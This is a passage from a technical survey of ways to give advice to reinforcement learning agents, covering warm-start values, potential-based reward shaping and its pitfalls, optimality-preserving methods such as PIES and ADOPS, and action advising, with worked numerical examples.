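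Koenig and Simmons also showed that no method can improve on n³ in the worst case if it starts without knowing what the actions do. To do better, the agent needs prior knowledge, which the designer can put into the starting values. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and a square on a grid is seven squares from the goal. No route from that square can take fewer than seven moves, so the designer can start its value at −7. If a wall makes the shortest route 12 moves long, −7 is still optimistic, and the agent will correct it. Under suitable conditions, such starting values have the same effect as potential-based reward shaping.

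Another model can also supply the values. *MemQ* (2026) describes a language-model agent that keeps a Q-value for each of its memories. When each new memory started with the average value of the memories it came from, the agent solved 51% of held-out coding problems. It solved 46% when every new memory started at 0.5 and 34% when they all started at 0. During training, however, starting at 0.5 worked slightly better than starting at the average.

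Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to read a text description of a maze and predict the whole table of Q-values. They also give a bound that helps to explain why the benefit of a warm start comes early. If E₀ is the largest error in the starting values, the largest error later on is at most

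(1 − ρ)ᵏ × E₀ / (1 − γ) + a remainder that doesn't depend on E₀,

where k counts blocks of updates and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The influence of the starting values therefore shrinks by a constant factor with each block. If ρ were 0.1, halving E₀ would save about seven blocks, however accurate the final values had to be. So a good start shifts the learning curve earlier without changing where it settles.

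But the bound assumes that the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action, so it doesn't cover an agent that goes left forever because of its starting values. The predictions also took time to produce. For each maze size, Banerjee and Tsukamoto spent about 20 hours generating 30,000 examples with solved Q-tables and training the model.

### Why this is harder in a neural network

A neural network's usual random starting weights give Q-values near 0, which is pessimistic when rewards are never negative. A designer can make all the outputs start high by raising the constant in the last layer, but the outputs share weights, and Rashid and colleagues show that this optimism doesn't last. They set the constant to 3 in ten small networks and trained them on a few data points. Away from those points, the outputs did not stay at 3 and differed widely between networks. In a reinforcement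 learning agent, training on familiar states can likewise lower the values of actions it has never tried.

Their solution keeps the optimism outside the network by adding a bonus of C/(N + 1)ᴹ to the network's Q-value when the agent chooses an action. N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and C and M are constants. The agent adds the same kind of bonus when it estimates the value of the next state. With C = 1 and M = 2, an untried action gets a bonus of 1, which drops to 0.25 after one try. In the two-action example, left would score 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 and right would score 1, so the agent would go right. This agent explored better than several alternatives in tasks with sparse rewards. In large tasks, however, it can only estimate N.

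The bonus encourages exploration but contains no knowledge about the task. Researchers have put such knowledge into the network by translating rules into weights, by pretraining the network on generated data, and by copying in a value function fitted beforehand.

### Turning an expert's rules into weights

In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2019) ask a person for a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action. Each check becomes a unit in a network, much like the rules in Maclin and Shavlik's agent, but the tree sets the agent's policy, while those rules adjust its Q-values.

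One of their examples is cart-pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The rule is to move left if the cart is right of centre, and otherwise to move right. The unit for this check has a weight of 1 on the cart's position and 0 on the other three inputs. If the position is 2, the unit's activation is 0.88, so the agent moves left with probability 0.88. It moves right the rest of the time, which lets it explore. Training can change the weights, the thresholds and the actions, and the tree can grow new checks where its existing ones leave the agent undecided.

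The agent has a second network that estimates values. It starts as a copy of the tree, because Silva and Gombolay didn't ask people to estimate values. An expert can therefore give the agent a sensible policy without knowing the value of any state, just as Maclin's advisers could state preferences without choosing Q-values.

The largest gain came in the full game of StarCraft II, a complex strategy game. The rules alone won between 11% and 14% of games against the built-in opponents. After training, the agent won every game at the two easiest levels, 82% at medium and 26% at hard. None of the other agents won a game in 5,000 episodes, even at the easiest level, including one that first learned to imitate the same rules and then switched to reinforcement learning. Because the rules already won some games, the agent had some reward to learn from at the start. An agent that never wins is in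 the same position as the one wandering along Koenig's row of states.

Silva and Gombolay also damaged the rules by reversing the sign of roughly 5%, 10% or 15% of the network's starting parameters. In a smaller StarCraft task, the average score fell from 8.9 to between 4.1 and 5.9, still well above the −1.3 of a network that started with random weights. In a simulated moon landing, the score fell from 86 to between 45 and 50, slightly below the 55 of random weights. So faulty rules still helped in the task where random exploration failed, but not in the one where it worked fairly well.

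Fifteen people, mostly computer science students, also wrote rules for two drones that had to follow wildfires. Each session took about 45 minutes. The score was the negative of the distance to the fires, so higher was better. Before training, their agents' median score was −23, better than the −52 that the best baseline reached after training. With training, their agents improved to −7.9. But the participants chose from ready-made checks such as "Fire 1 is to my west", so this method, like the earlier Wisconsin ones, needs inputs with a clear meaning.

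### Pretraining on a rough model of the task

A language model can describe how a robot's body moves without knowing which actions are best. *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to prepare the value network. GPT-5.5 is given a description of the robot, including what each input and action means and, where available, details such as the masses of its parts. It writes an analysis of how the robot moves, then turns it into a short program that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

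The researchers run this program on 7 million random pairs of states and actions. They use the results to train the encoder, the first part of the value network, to predict the program's next state. The encoder turns a state and an action into internal features, and the later layers, which start from scratch, turn those features into a Q-value. The pretraining therefore gives the agent features that may make it easier to learn which states are good, but no information about which ones are.

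Before reinforcement learning begins, Liu and colleagues average the encoder's weights with a fresh set of random weights. Long pretraining can make a network less able to learn from new data, and the averaging is meant to prevent this. In their tests, pretraining helped only with the averaging. Without it, the agent scored 1.76 after a million steps on the Gym tasks described below, about the same as the 1.78 it scored with no pretraining.

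They tested the method on five simulated walking and running tasks from OpenAI Gym and seven harder ones, with dog and humanoid bodies, from the DeepMind Control Suite. Gym scores are scaled so that random actions score 0 and a standard algorithm scores 1 after a million steps. The maximum Control Suite score is 1,000.

| Tasks | Steps | Without ProDVI | With ProDVI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
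| Gym | 250,000 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| Gym | 500,000 | 1.45 | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Gym | 1,000,000 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 0.07 |
| Control Suite | 250,000 | 394 | 433 | 39 |
| Control Suite | 500,000 | 628 | 646 | 18 |

On Gym, the gain shrinks from 27% at 250,000 steps to 4% at a million, where the confidence intervals overlap. We would expect this if pretraining mainly saves time. The agent in the table also learns to predict the next state during ordinary training, so it can gradually learn what pretraining taught it. When Liu and colleagues removed next-state prediction from ordinary training, the gain started at 0.33 and was still 0.21 after a million steps.

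The size of the early gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues chose the amount of pretraining data and the averaging weight using the same Gym tasks as in the table. When they had GPT-5.5 write two new programs, the scores at 250,000 steps were 1.19 and 1.24, so the gain was only 0.14 to 0.19.

The programs were bad at predicting motion, with a mean squared error of about 14,000 for the four-legged Ant robot. Yet in most of the tasks, a network pretrained on these programs learned to predict real motion slightly faster than one that started from scratch. The programs may have helped because they can capture which joint affects which part of the body even when they get the size of a movement badly wrong.

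### Copying actions or copying the value of states

Advice from a language model can also be a complete but flawed policy. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, compare two ways of using such a policy. Their main task, UnlockPickup, extends DoorKey. After unlocking the door, the agent must put down the key and pick up a box in the next room, and it gets a reward only once it has the box. Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes the advice as a program in RLang, a language for describing task knowledge.

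The first method runs the advice program, keeps the successful episodes and trains a Q-network on them. These episodes contain only the program's actions, so the agent starts out copying the program, including any mistakes.

The second method, value warm start, teaches the agent which states are promising without telling it what to do there:

1. Run the advice program for 200 episodes and keep them all, including the failures.
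2. Train a network to imitate the advice using only what the agent can see. The advice program knows the whole grid, but the agent sees only part of it.
3. Run the imitator for another 200 episodes. For each observation o, record the discounted reward that followed.
4. Train a second network, V(o), to predict that reward.
5. Copy V into the Q-network so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

All actions start with the same value, so the agent has no preference among them at first, but it can learn one quickly. Suppose the current observation is worth 0.60, turning left leads to one worth 0.70, and turning right leads to one worth 0.50. With γ = 0.99, the first updates move the Q-value of left up towards 0.69 and the Q-value of right down towards 0.50. The agent can therefore tell a good move from a bad one after a single step, long before it reaches the box, whereas an agent whose values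 all start at 0 would learn nothing from either move.

To test the effect of wrong advice, Kadkol and Wong divided a program that solved the task perfectly into eight sub-skills. They made 15 damaged versions by taking one or two sub-skills from a set of five (finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it and finding the box) and replacing them with random actions. An agent without advice scored close to zero throughout.

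With value warm start, the agent learned well despite most of the damage. Random actions when picking up the key or opening the door barely lowered the advice's own score, which was still about 0.88, and the agent approached 0.9 within about 500,000 steps. Advice that could not navigate to the door scored 0.56, but the agent learned almost as fast. Damaging the sub-skill for finding the box did the most harm. That advice scored only about 0.2, and the agent needed nearly all of training to reach a level similar to the others. With two damaged sub-skills, the slowest agent levelled off at around 0.6.

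The first method's agents started with high scores when the advice was good, but their scores then collapsed to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, the agents with one damaged sub-skill had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7. Scores did not collapse this way with value warm start.

Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to the copied actions, which value warm start does not use. Once the agent starts learning for itself, its updates overwrite the copied behaviour before it has learned to replace the damaged sub-skill. The reward comes only after all the stages, so an agent that can no longer complete one of them may earn nothing.

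Damage to the advice probably doesn't fully explain the collapse, because agents whose advice still scored 0.88 also collapsed, though later. The way the agents explored probably doesn't fully explain it either, because both methods let the advice choose some of the actions during training (a quarter at first and 2.5% after the first fifth of training), yet only the first method collapsed. Kadkol and Wong didn't test an agent that received only this help with exploration, which makes it harder to say how much the starting values contributed to the gain over the agent without advice.

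Value warm start also has a drawback. Its agent scores close to zero at first because it begins with no preference among actions, while the agent that copies actions can do well immediately. An experimenter who measured only early performance would therefore have chosen copying, even though its performance later collapsed.

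## Can advice be given through rewards without changing the goal?

Value warm start changes the agent's initial estimates but not its rewards. A designer can also give the agent extra rewards for making progress, which is called reward shaping, a term from experimental psychology. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that B. F. Skinner trained a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it. However, the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task.

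Suppose the designer of DoorKey adds a bonus of 1 whenever the agent picks up the key. For simplicity, assume each stage takes one step: picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent that finishes the task collects 1 for the key, nothing for the door and 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for the goal, or 1.81 in total. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key forever collects 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy under the new rewards never opens the door.

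A small enough bonus would avoid this. Here it must stay below 0.19, but if the goal were 20 steps from the key instead of two, the limit would fall to about 0.03. The safe size therefore depends on distances that the designer may not know.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they taught a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

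### Extra rewards that cancel out

The bicycle needed a penalty for riding away that matched the reward for riding closer. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form of such rewards. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

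[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and each later potential cancels the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N). If the final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches 0 as N grows, provided the potentials are bounded.

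In DoorKey, let the potential be 0 without the key, 1 with the key, 2 once the door is open, and 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. The three extra rewards are then

- picking up the key: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9;
- opening the door: 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8;
- reaching the goal: 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2.

The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0, so finishing the task is still worth 0.81, as it was without shaping. Dropping the key now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, or −0.9 after one step of discounting. This cancels the 0.9 for picking it up, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

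In the last step, the agent receives 1 − 2 = −1 for reaching the goal. This is still better than staying in the second room, which gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 per step, or −2 in total if the agent stays forever.

As Harutyunyan and colleagues note, Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards that are safe in every task when the designer doesn't know how actions change the state. A designer who knows more about a particular task can sometimes use other rewards safely, such as a key bonus of less than 0.19.

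### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The potentials cancel because each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added. No move follows the end of an episode to subtract the final state's potential, so any potential there stays in the total.

Suppose the second room also contains a trapdoor, which ends the episode without a reward. From the open door, the trapdoor is one step away and the goal is ten. If the designer leaves the potential at 2 in both final states, falling through the trapdoor is worth 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Reaching the goal is worth 0.9⁹ from the task's reward plus 0.9¹⁰ × 2 − 2 from the shaping, or about −0.92, so the agent learns to use the trapdoor. With a final potential of 0, the trapdoor is worth −2 and the goal about −1.61, so the goal is again the better choice.

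The rule also covers episodes that stop because time runs out, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A designer can easily miss this, because the agent may be on an ordinary square with an ordinary potential at that moment.

### Shaping as a set of starting values

Although the extra rewards always cancel, they help because the agent receives them early and loses them later. In DoorKey, the agent gets 0.9 the first time it picks up the key, long before it has seen the goal, so its Q-value for that action rises at once.

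In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. Agent A starts with some table of Q-values and receives the extra rewards. Agent B starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to each value in state s, and receives only the task's reward. Wiewiora proved that B's Q-values stay exactly Φ(s) above A's throughout training.

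This is true at the start. Suppose it is still true before some step from s to s′. In terms of A's values Q, the two agents' errors, which they multiply by α and add to their old estimates, are

A: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

B: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two lines equal. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates still differ by Φ(s). For example, when the agents first open the door with α = 0.5, A's Q-value moves halfway from 0 to 0.8, reaching 0.4, and B's moves halfway from 1 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, reaching 1.4.

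Within a state, the gap is the same for every action, so an agent that chooses actions by comparing Q-values, such as an ε-greedy agent, behaves the same way in both cases. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent uses a table should set the starting values and leave the rewards alone.

Potential-based shaping is therefore a form of soft advice. Like a warm start, it has less influence as the agent gains experience. It also shares a warm start's weaknesses, since a badly chosen potential can make the starting values too low or too high.

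The proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table and that the potential is fixed. Extra rewards remain useful for neural networks, whose starting values are hard to set. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during training without changing the best policy, but no set of starting values has the same effect as a changing potential.

Modern training programs can also break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantees still hold with replay buffers, which store past steps for reuse, and reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training. A buffer may contain extra rewards calculated from an outdated potential. Rescaling may divide the 0.9 for picking up the key and the −1 for dropping it by different numbers, so that picking up and dropping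 the key repeatedly earns a small net reward.

### Why a perfect potential can fail

If the potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, every best action earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action earns less. The agent could then in principle recognise a good move after one try, but Müller and Kudenko showed that this works only if the agent's starting Q-values match the potential.

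In a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the true value of a square nine steps from the goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A step towards the goal earns an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.478 − 0.430 = 0, and a step away earns 0.9 × 0.387 − 0.430 = −0.08. On the first visit, the Q-value moves from its starting value towards a target of the extra reward plus 0.9 times the starting value of the next square.

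| Starting Q-value | Target after a step towards the goal | Target after a step away | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Both values fall, so the agent goes on to try every action |
| 0 | 0 | −0.08 | The good step looks no better than an untried action |
| −0.01 | −0.009 | −0.091 | Only the good step's value rises, so the agent repeats it |
| −1 | −0.90 | −0.98 | Both values rise, so the agent repeats whatever it tried first |

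Müller and Kudenko tested a perfect potential on a 25 by 25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned it quickly but took much longer to perform steadily. A start only 0.01 away from zero solved this problem. (Müller and Kudenko give the value as 0.01, but their explanation requires −0.01, as in the table.)

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This is the same as adding the constant to all the starting Q-values, by Wiewiora's result. If the starting Q-values are −1, for instance, adding 1 to the potentials brings them to 0. When every ordinary step has a reward r, the constant should be r/(1 − γ) − Q_start, where Q_start is the starting Q-value.

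In a second grid experiment, the potential measured the distance to the goal, and the agent's only task reward was 1, given at the goal. For each of three starting values (−1, 0 and 1), only agents with the matching constant learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

The constant can cause trouble at the end of an episode, where the potential has to stay at 0. Müller and Kudenko also tried a reward of −1 for every step with γ = 0.95, which makes the constant −20 when the starting values are 0. Whenever an episode ends, the agent moves from a potential near −20 to one of 0 and earns an extra reward of about 20, even if it has only run out of time. In some runs the agent learned the route very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where the time had once run out.

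The constant also helped agents with deep networks, although Müller and Kudenko corrected only for the step reward in these agents because a network's starting values vary and drift. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed, which is imperfect advice because the car must slow down each time it reverses direction. The constant that cancelled this reward gave the best and most reliable results, and most of the other constants they tried failed.

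The size of the potentials also matters. With starting values of 0 and a reward only at the goal, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. The scores of 1 and 2 in DoorKey break this rule, which is why the agent received −1 for reaching the goal. That reward lowers the Q-value of the final move, so the agent will try other actions in the second room before it repeats the correct one. With potentials of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the three shaped rewards are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.2, so the first try of each correct step raises its Q-value.

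Discounting can also make the reward for a small improvement negative. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.80 to 0.85 earns 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.80 = −0.035. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with a potential that grows exponentially with the original score. With a base of 32 and γ = 0.95, any rise of more than about 0.015 in the original score earns a positive reward, however high the score already is.

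Even a well-chosen potential may not speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based shaping with ordinary extra rewards on a simulated humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scaling, which would make them easier to tune.

### Advice about actions

A potential scores states, but people often give advice about actions, such as "when you face the key, pick it up". In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. Their first version, look-ahead advice, uses the extra reward

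F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum cancels as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the trap this creates. If an adviser sets Φ to 1 for the recommended action and 0 for everything else, then without discounting the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 for following the advice.

The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, taking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). If Φ is 0.5 for picking up the key, the agent prefers that action by 0.5 at first. After one try that leads nowhere, with α = 0.5, the Q-value is −0.25 and the sum is 0.25. The hint faded the same way when the designer set the starting Q-value to 0.5.

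Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one by adding the reward Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ, where s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards from any step onwards, every term cancels except −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ. The agent can no longer affect that term, so it can compare its Q-values as usual. But the reward now depends on how the agent reached the state, which violates an assumption of standard Q-learning proofs. Wiewiora and colleagues developed a theory only for look-ahead advice.

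### Turning any reward into a potential

A potential over actions is still awkward to write. Most advisers would rather say "1 point for moving right or down" and let a program find a potential that has this effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning one during training. If R† is the adviser's reward, the agent keeps a second table Φ(s, a), which starts at 0 and which it updates after each step by

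Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R† + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ],

where β is a learning rate. Once Φ has settled, the bracket is 0 on average, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R† on average. The agent receives the adviser's reward in the form of a potential.

One test of the method used a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and gave 1 point for each move right or down. An agent that received these points directly got worse with practice, because it found a loop that earned points forever. An agent that used the learned potential instead reached the goal much sooner than one without advice. The method also did better than several other forms of shaping at balancing a pole on a cart.

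Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the extra rewards would not change the best policy because they should sum to −Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, which is 0. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that the sum is −Φ₀ only for the first action. For an action at a later time t, the remaining extra rewards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), which depends on the action and is usually not 0. Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials avoid this problem because they depend only on the state, so the leftover term is the same for every action.

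If the extra reward equals R† on average, the agent is in effect learning a task whose reward is the original one plus R†, which makes the result less surprising. The bicycle agent rode in circles because its reward was also a sum of this kind.

Behboudian and colleagues showed the failure on a 2 by 2 grid where the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The 2015 experiments had not exposed this weakness because they used only helpful advice.

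The obvious fix is to add the current potential back and choose actions by Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). With this change, the agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice, but good advice now made it learn more slowly than an agent with no advice. Because Φ learns from −R†, it becomes steadily more negative for recommended actions. The agent's earlier extra rewards were calculated from older, less negative values, so adding the latest Φ subtracts more than those rewards added. This discourages the recommended actions until Φ settles, which took about 50 episodes even on this small grid.

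Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the task and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the agent uses only Q. With bad advice, the agent found the best route soon after ξ reached 0. Good advice sped up learning on the larger grid, the pole-balancing task and Mountain Car.

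The designer still has to choose how fast the weight falls. Ideally it falls more slowly for good advice than for bad, so the designer has to judge the advice in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because the agent may waste time on bad advice and make too little use of good advice. The shrinking penalties for Maclin's football players had the same weakness.

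### Correcting a reward only when it misleads

All these methods either make the extra rewards cancel out or phase out the advice. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that both approaches can fail on a hard task. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player scores very rarely, and gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus contains no knowledge of the game, but the mathematics is the same for any extra reward. Such a bonus can also mislead the agent, since earlier agents had learned to seek out danger in this game because it was novel.

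Some methods of giving advice through bonuses preserve the best policy in theory, but this is of little use to an agent that never gets near that policy. One earlier method gives each bonus immediately and subtracts them all at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, it has to divide a bonus from the first step by γᴺ⁻¹ to cancel it at step N. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 requires a final penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still significantly worse than never subtracting it. A version of PIES did well at first, then got worse as the bonus faded to zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

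Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter the agent's judgement of an action. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately. If an action is worse than the current policy's average on task reward alone, but not when bonuses are included, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is worse than average with bonuses too. If an action is at least as good as average on task reward but falls below average when bonuses are included, ADOPS raises the bonus until it no longer does.

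For example, suppose the agent in DoorKey is holding the key, and its current policy has an expected return of 0.5 from the task and 0.2 from bonuses, or 0.7 in total. Dropping the key would reduce the expected task return to 0.3, but would earn a bonus of 0.6 immediately and an expected 0.18 later. The total of 1.08 would make dropping the key look better than average, so ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 0.6 to just under 0.22, which brings the total just below 0.7. If the immediate bonus had been 0.1, the total would have been 0.58, and ADOPS would not have changed it.

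ADOPS allows different actions to lead to different amounts of bonus, which potential-based rewards over states do not allow. Forbes and colleagues proved that the best policies for the task remain the best. This is consistent with Ng's converse because ADOPS uses estimates of what each action is worth in the task at hand. The proof assumes that those estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve.

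Early in training the estimates are poor, so a variant called ADOPES phases the corrections in gradually. All the versions scored significantly higher than PIES and the cancelling methods, but only ADOPES scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). Forbes and colleagues didn't test advice from a person. An adviser's reward could replace the novelty bonus, but the agent would then have to use its own estimates to detect bad advice. Those estimates are least reliable at the start of training, when the agent needs advice most.

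## How can advice steer which action the agent tries?

An adviser can also influence only the agent's next action, without changing its rewards or values. Researchers call this action advising. Bad advice slows the agent's learning, but it can't change which policy is best, because the agent still learns from the task's own reward.

### Stepping in while the agent learns

*A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) was among the first papers to combine reinforcement learning with a teacher who watches the agent and occasionally supplies an action.

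In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) had the teacher perform the whole task. The agent stored the states, actions and rewards as a "lesson" and learned from it repeatedly, as it did from its own attempts. These lessons are demonstrations rather than advice. The agent could do better than its teacher because it estimated how good each demonstrated action was instead of simply copying it.

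One of Lin's robots had to dock with a battery charger by driving into it. Without a teacher it never learned to dock, because it quickly learned to avoid obstacles and so stopped bumping into the charger. It could learn the task after one lesson, and learned it rapidly after four. In a simulated game about finding food and escaping enemies, two lessons made almost no difference in an easy version. In a harder version, they sped up learning but didn't clearly change the final performance.

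### Following the adviser less and less

The agent can follow the adviser with a probability that falls over time. If the probability starts at 0.8 and falls by 1% per episode, it is about 0.29 after 100 episodes and 0.04 after 300. Kadkol and Wong's agents used this kind of schedule. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method by Fernando Fernández and Manuela Veloso in which the adviser is a policy from a previous task. The agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and its own policy the rest of the time.

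A fixed schedule fades good and bad advice equally fast. Wijesinghe, Vithanage and colleagues (2021), in *Transferring Domain Knowledge with an Adviser in Continuous Tasks*, instead compare the agent's current estimates for the two proposed actions. The agent takes the adviser's action with probability

e^(Q_adviser/T) / [ e^(Q_adviser/T) + e^(C × Q_agent/T) ],

where T controls how much the difference in value matters. C is the agent's confidence in itself, which starts at 0 and approaches 1 as it completes more episodes. (The published formula has minus signs, which would favour the worse action and contradict the explanation beside it.)

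Suppose T = 0.2, the adviser's action is worth 0.5 and the agent's own is worth 0.8. The agent follows the adviser 92% of the time at first, but eventually only 18%. If the values were swapped, it would still follow the adviser 82% of the time at the end. The method works only when the values are positive. In a task that penalises every step, all the values are negative, so setting C to 0 makes the agent favour its own action at the start.

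Wijesinghe and colleagues tested advised agents on four simulated control tasks, mostly with simple hand-written advisers. In every task, the advised agent scored higher than an unadvised one, even though the adviser alone scored lower than both. In the two-legged walking task, the adviser scored 20, the unadvised agent 150 and the advised agent 190. The gain in the moon-landing task was only about 1 point. The advised agent also used the adviser's actions as targets when it updated its policy, so better exploration may explain only part of the improvement.

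### Adding a bonus when the agent chooses

A gentler method has the agent choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + H(s, a), where H(s, a) is a bonus added to the Q-value. The updates still use Q alone. Heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which Reinaldo Bianchi and colleagues developed in the 2000s, works this way. So does PIES, which learns its bonus from the adviser's rewards.

The agent's updates can correct a bad hint given as a warm start, but they never change H, so a bad bonus stays. Suppose the adviser gives "pick up" a bonus of 0.5 whenever a key is nearby, but the agent is facing the wrong way. The best action is worth 0.59. Picking up only wastes a step, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. With the bonus it scores 1.03, so the agent keeps trying to pick up the key until it happens to explore, even though its Q-values correctly rank another action higher. The designer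 therefore has to keep the bonus small or phase it out. Once the bonus is gone, the agent can act on its correct Q-values immediately.

### Multiplying two policies

If the agent and the adviser both give a probability for each action, the agent can multiply the two and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an example with three actions:

| Action | Agent | Adviser | Product | Combined |
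|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Turn left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Move forward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

If the adviser has no preference, the agent's probabilities don't change. If the agent later gives turning left a probability of 98% and each of the other two actions 1%, the combined probability of turning left is 92%, so experience can overrule the adviser. An adviser can also give hard advice, which rules out an action completely by giving it a probability of 0.

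In 2013 Shane Griffith and colleagues used this multiplication to learn from people who approve or disapprove of an agent's actions. Their method, policy shaping, treats each comment as evidence about whether the action was right, instead of turning it into a reward. Let Δ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for an action in a given state, and let C be the probability that any one comment is correct. The probability that the action is right is then

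C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

This follows from Bayes' rule if the action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any advice and the adviser's errors are independent. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same factor.

With two net approvals and C = 0.9, the probability is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988. With C = 0.6, it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692. The less reliable adviser would need 11 net approvals to reach the same probability. If C is 0.5, the comments have no effect.

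The designer has to estimate C, and an estimate that is too high makes the agent overconfident. People also tend to repeat their mistakes. Someone who misunderstands a situation may approve the same wrong action ten times, and the formula counts each approval as independent evidence.

### Advice that comes with a level of uncertainty

Policy shaping uses one reliability value for all of the adviser's advice, but people are usually surer about some things than others. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) attaches an uncertainty to each piece of advice. The task is Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The adviser rates squares from −2 to +2 before training, and a program converts each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that the square is good, disbelief d, and uncertainty u.

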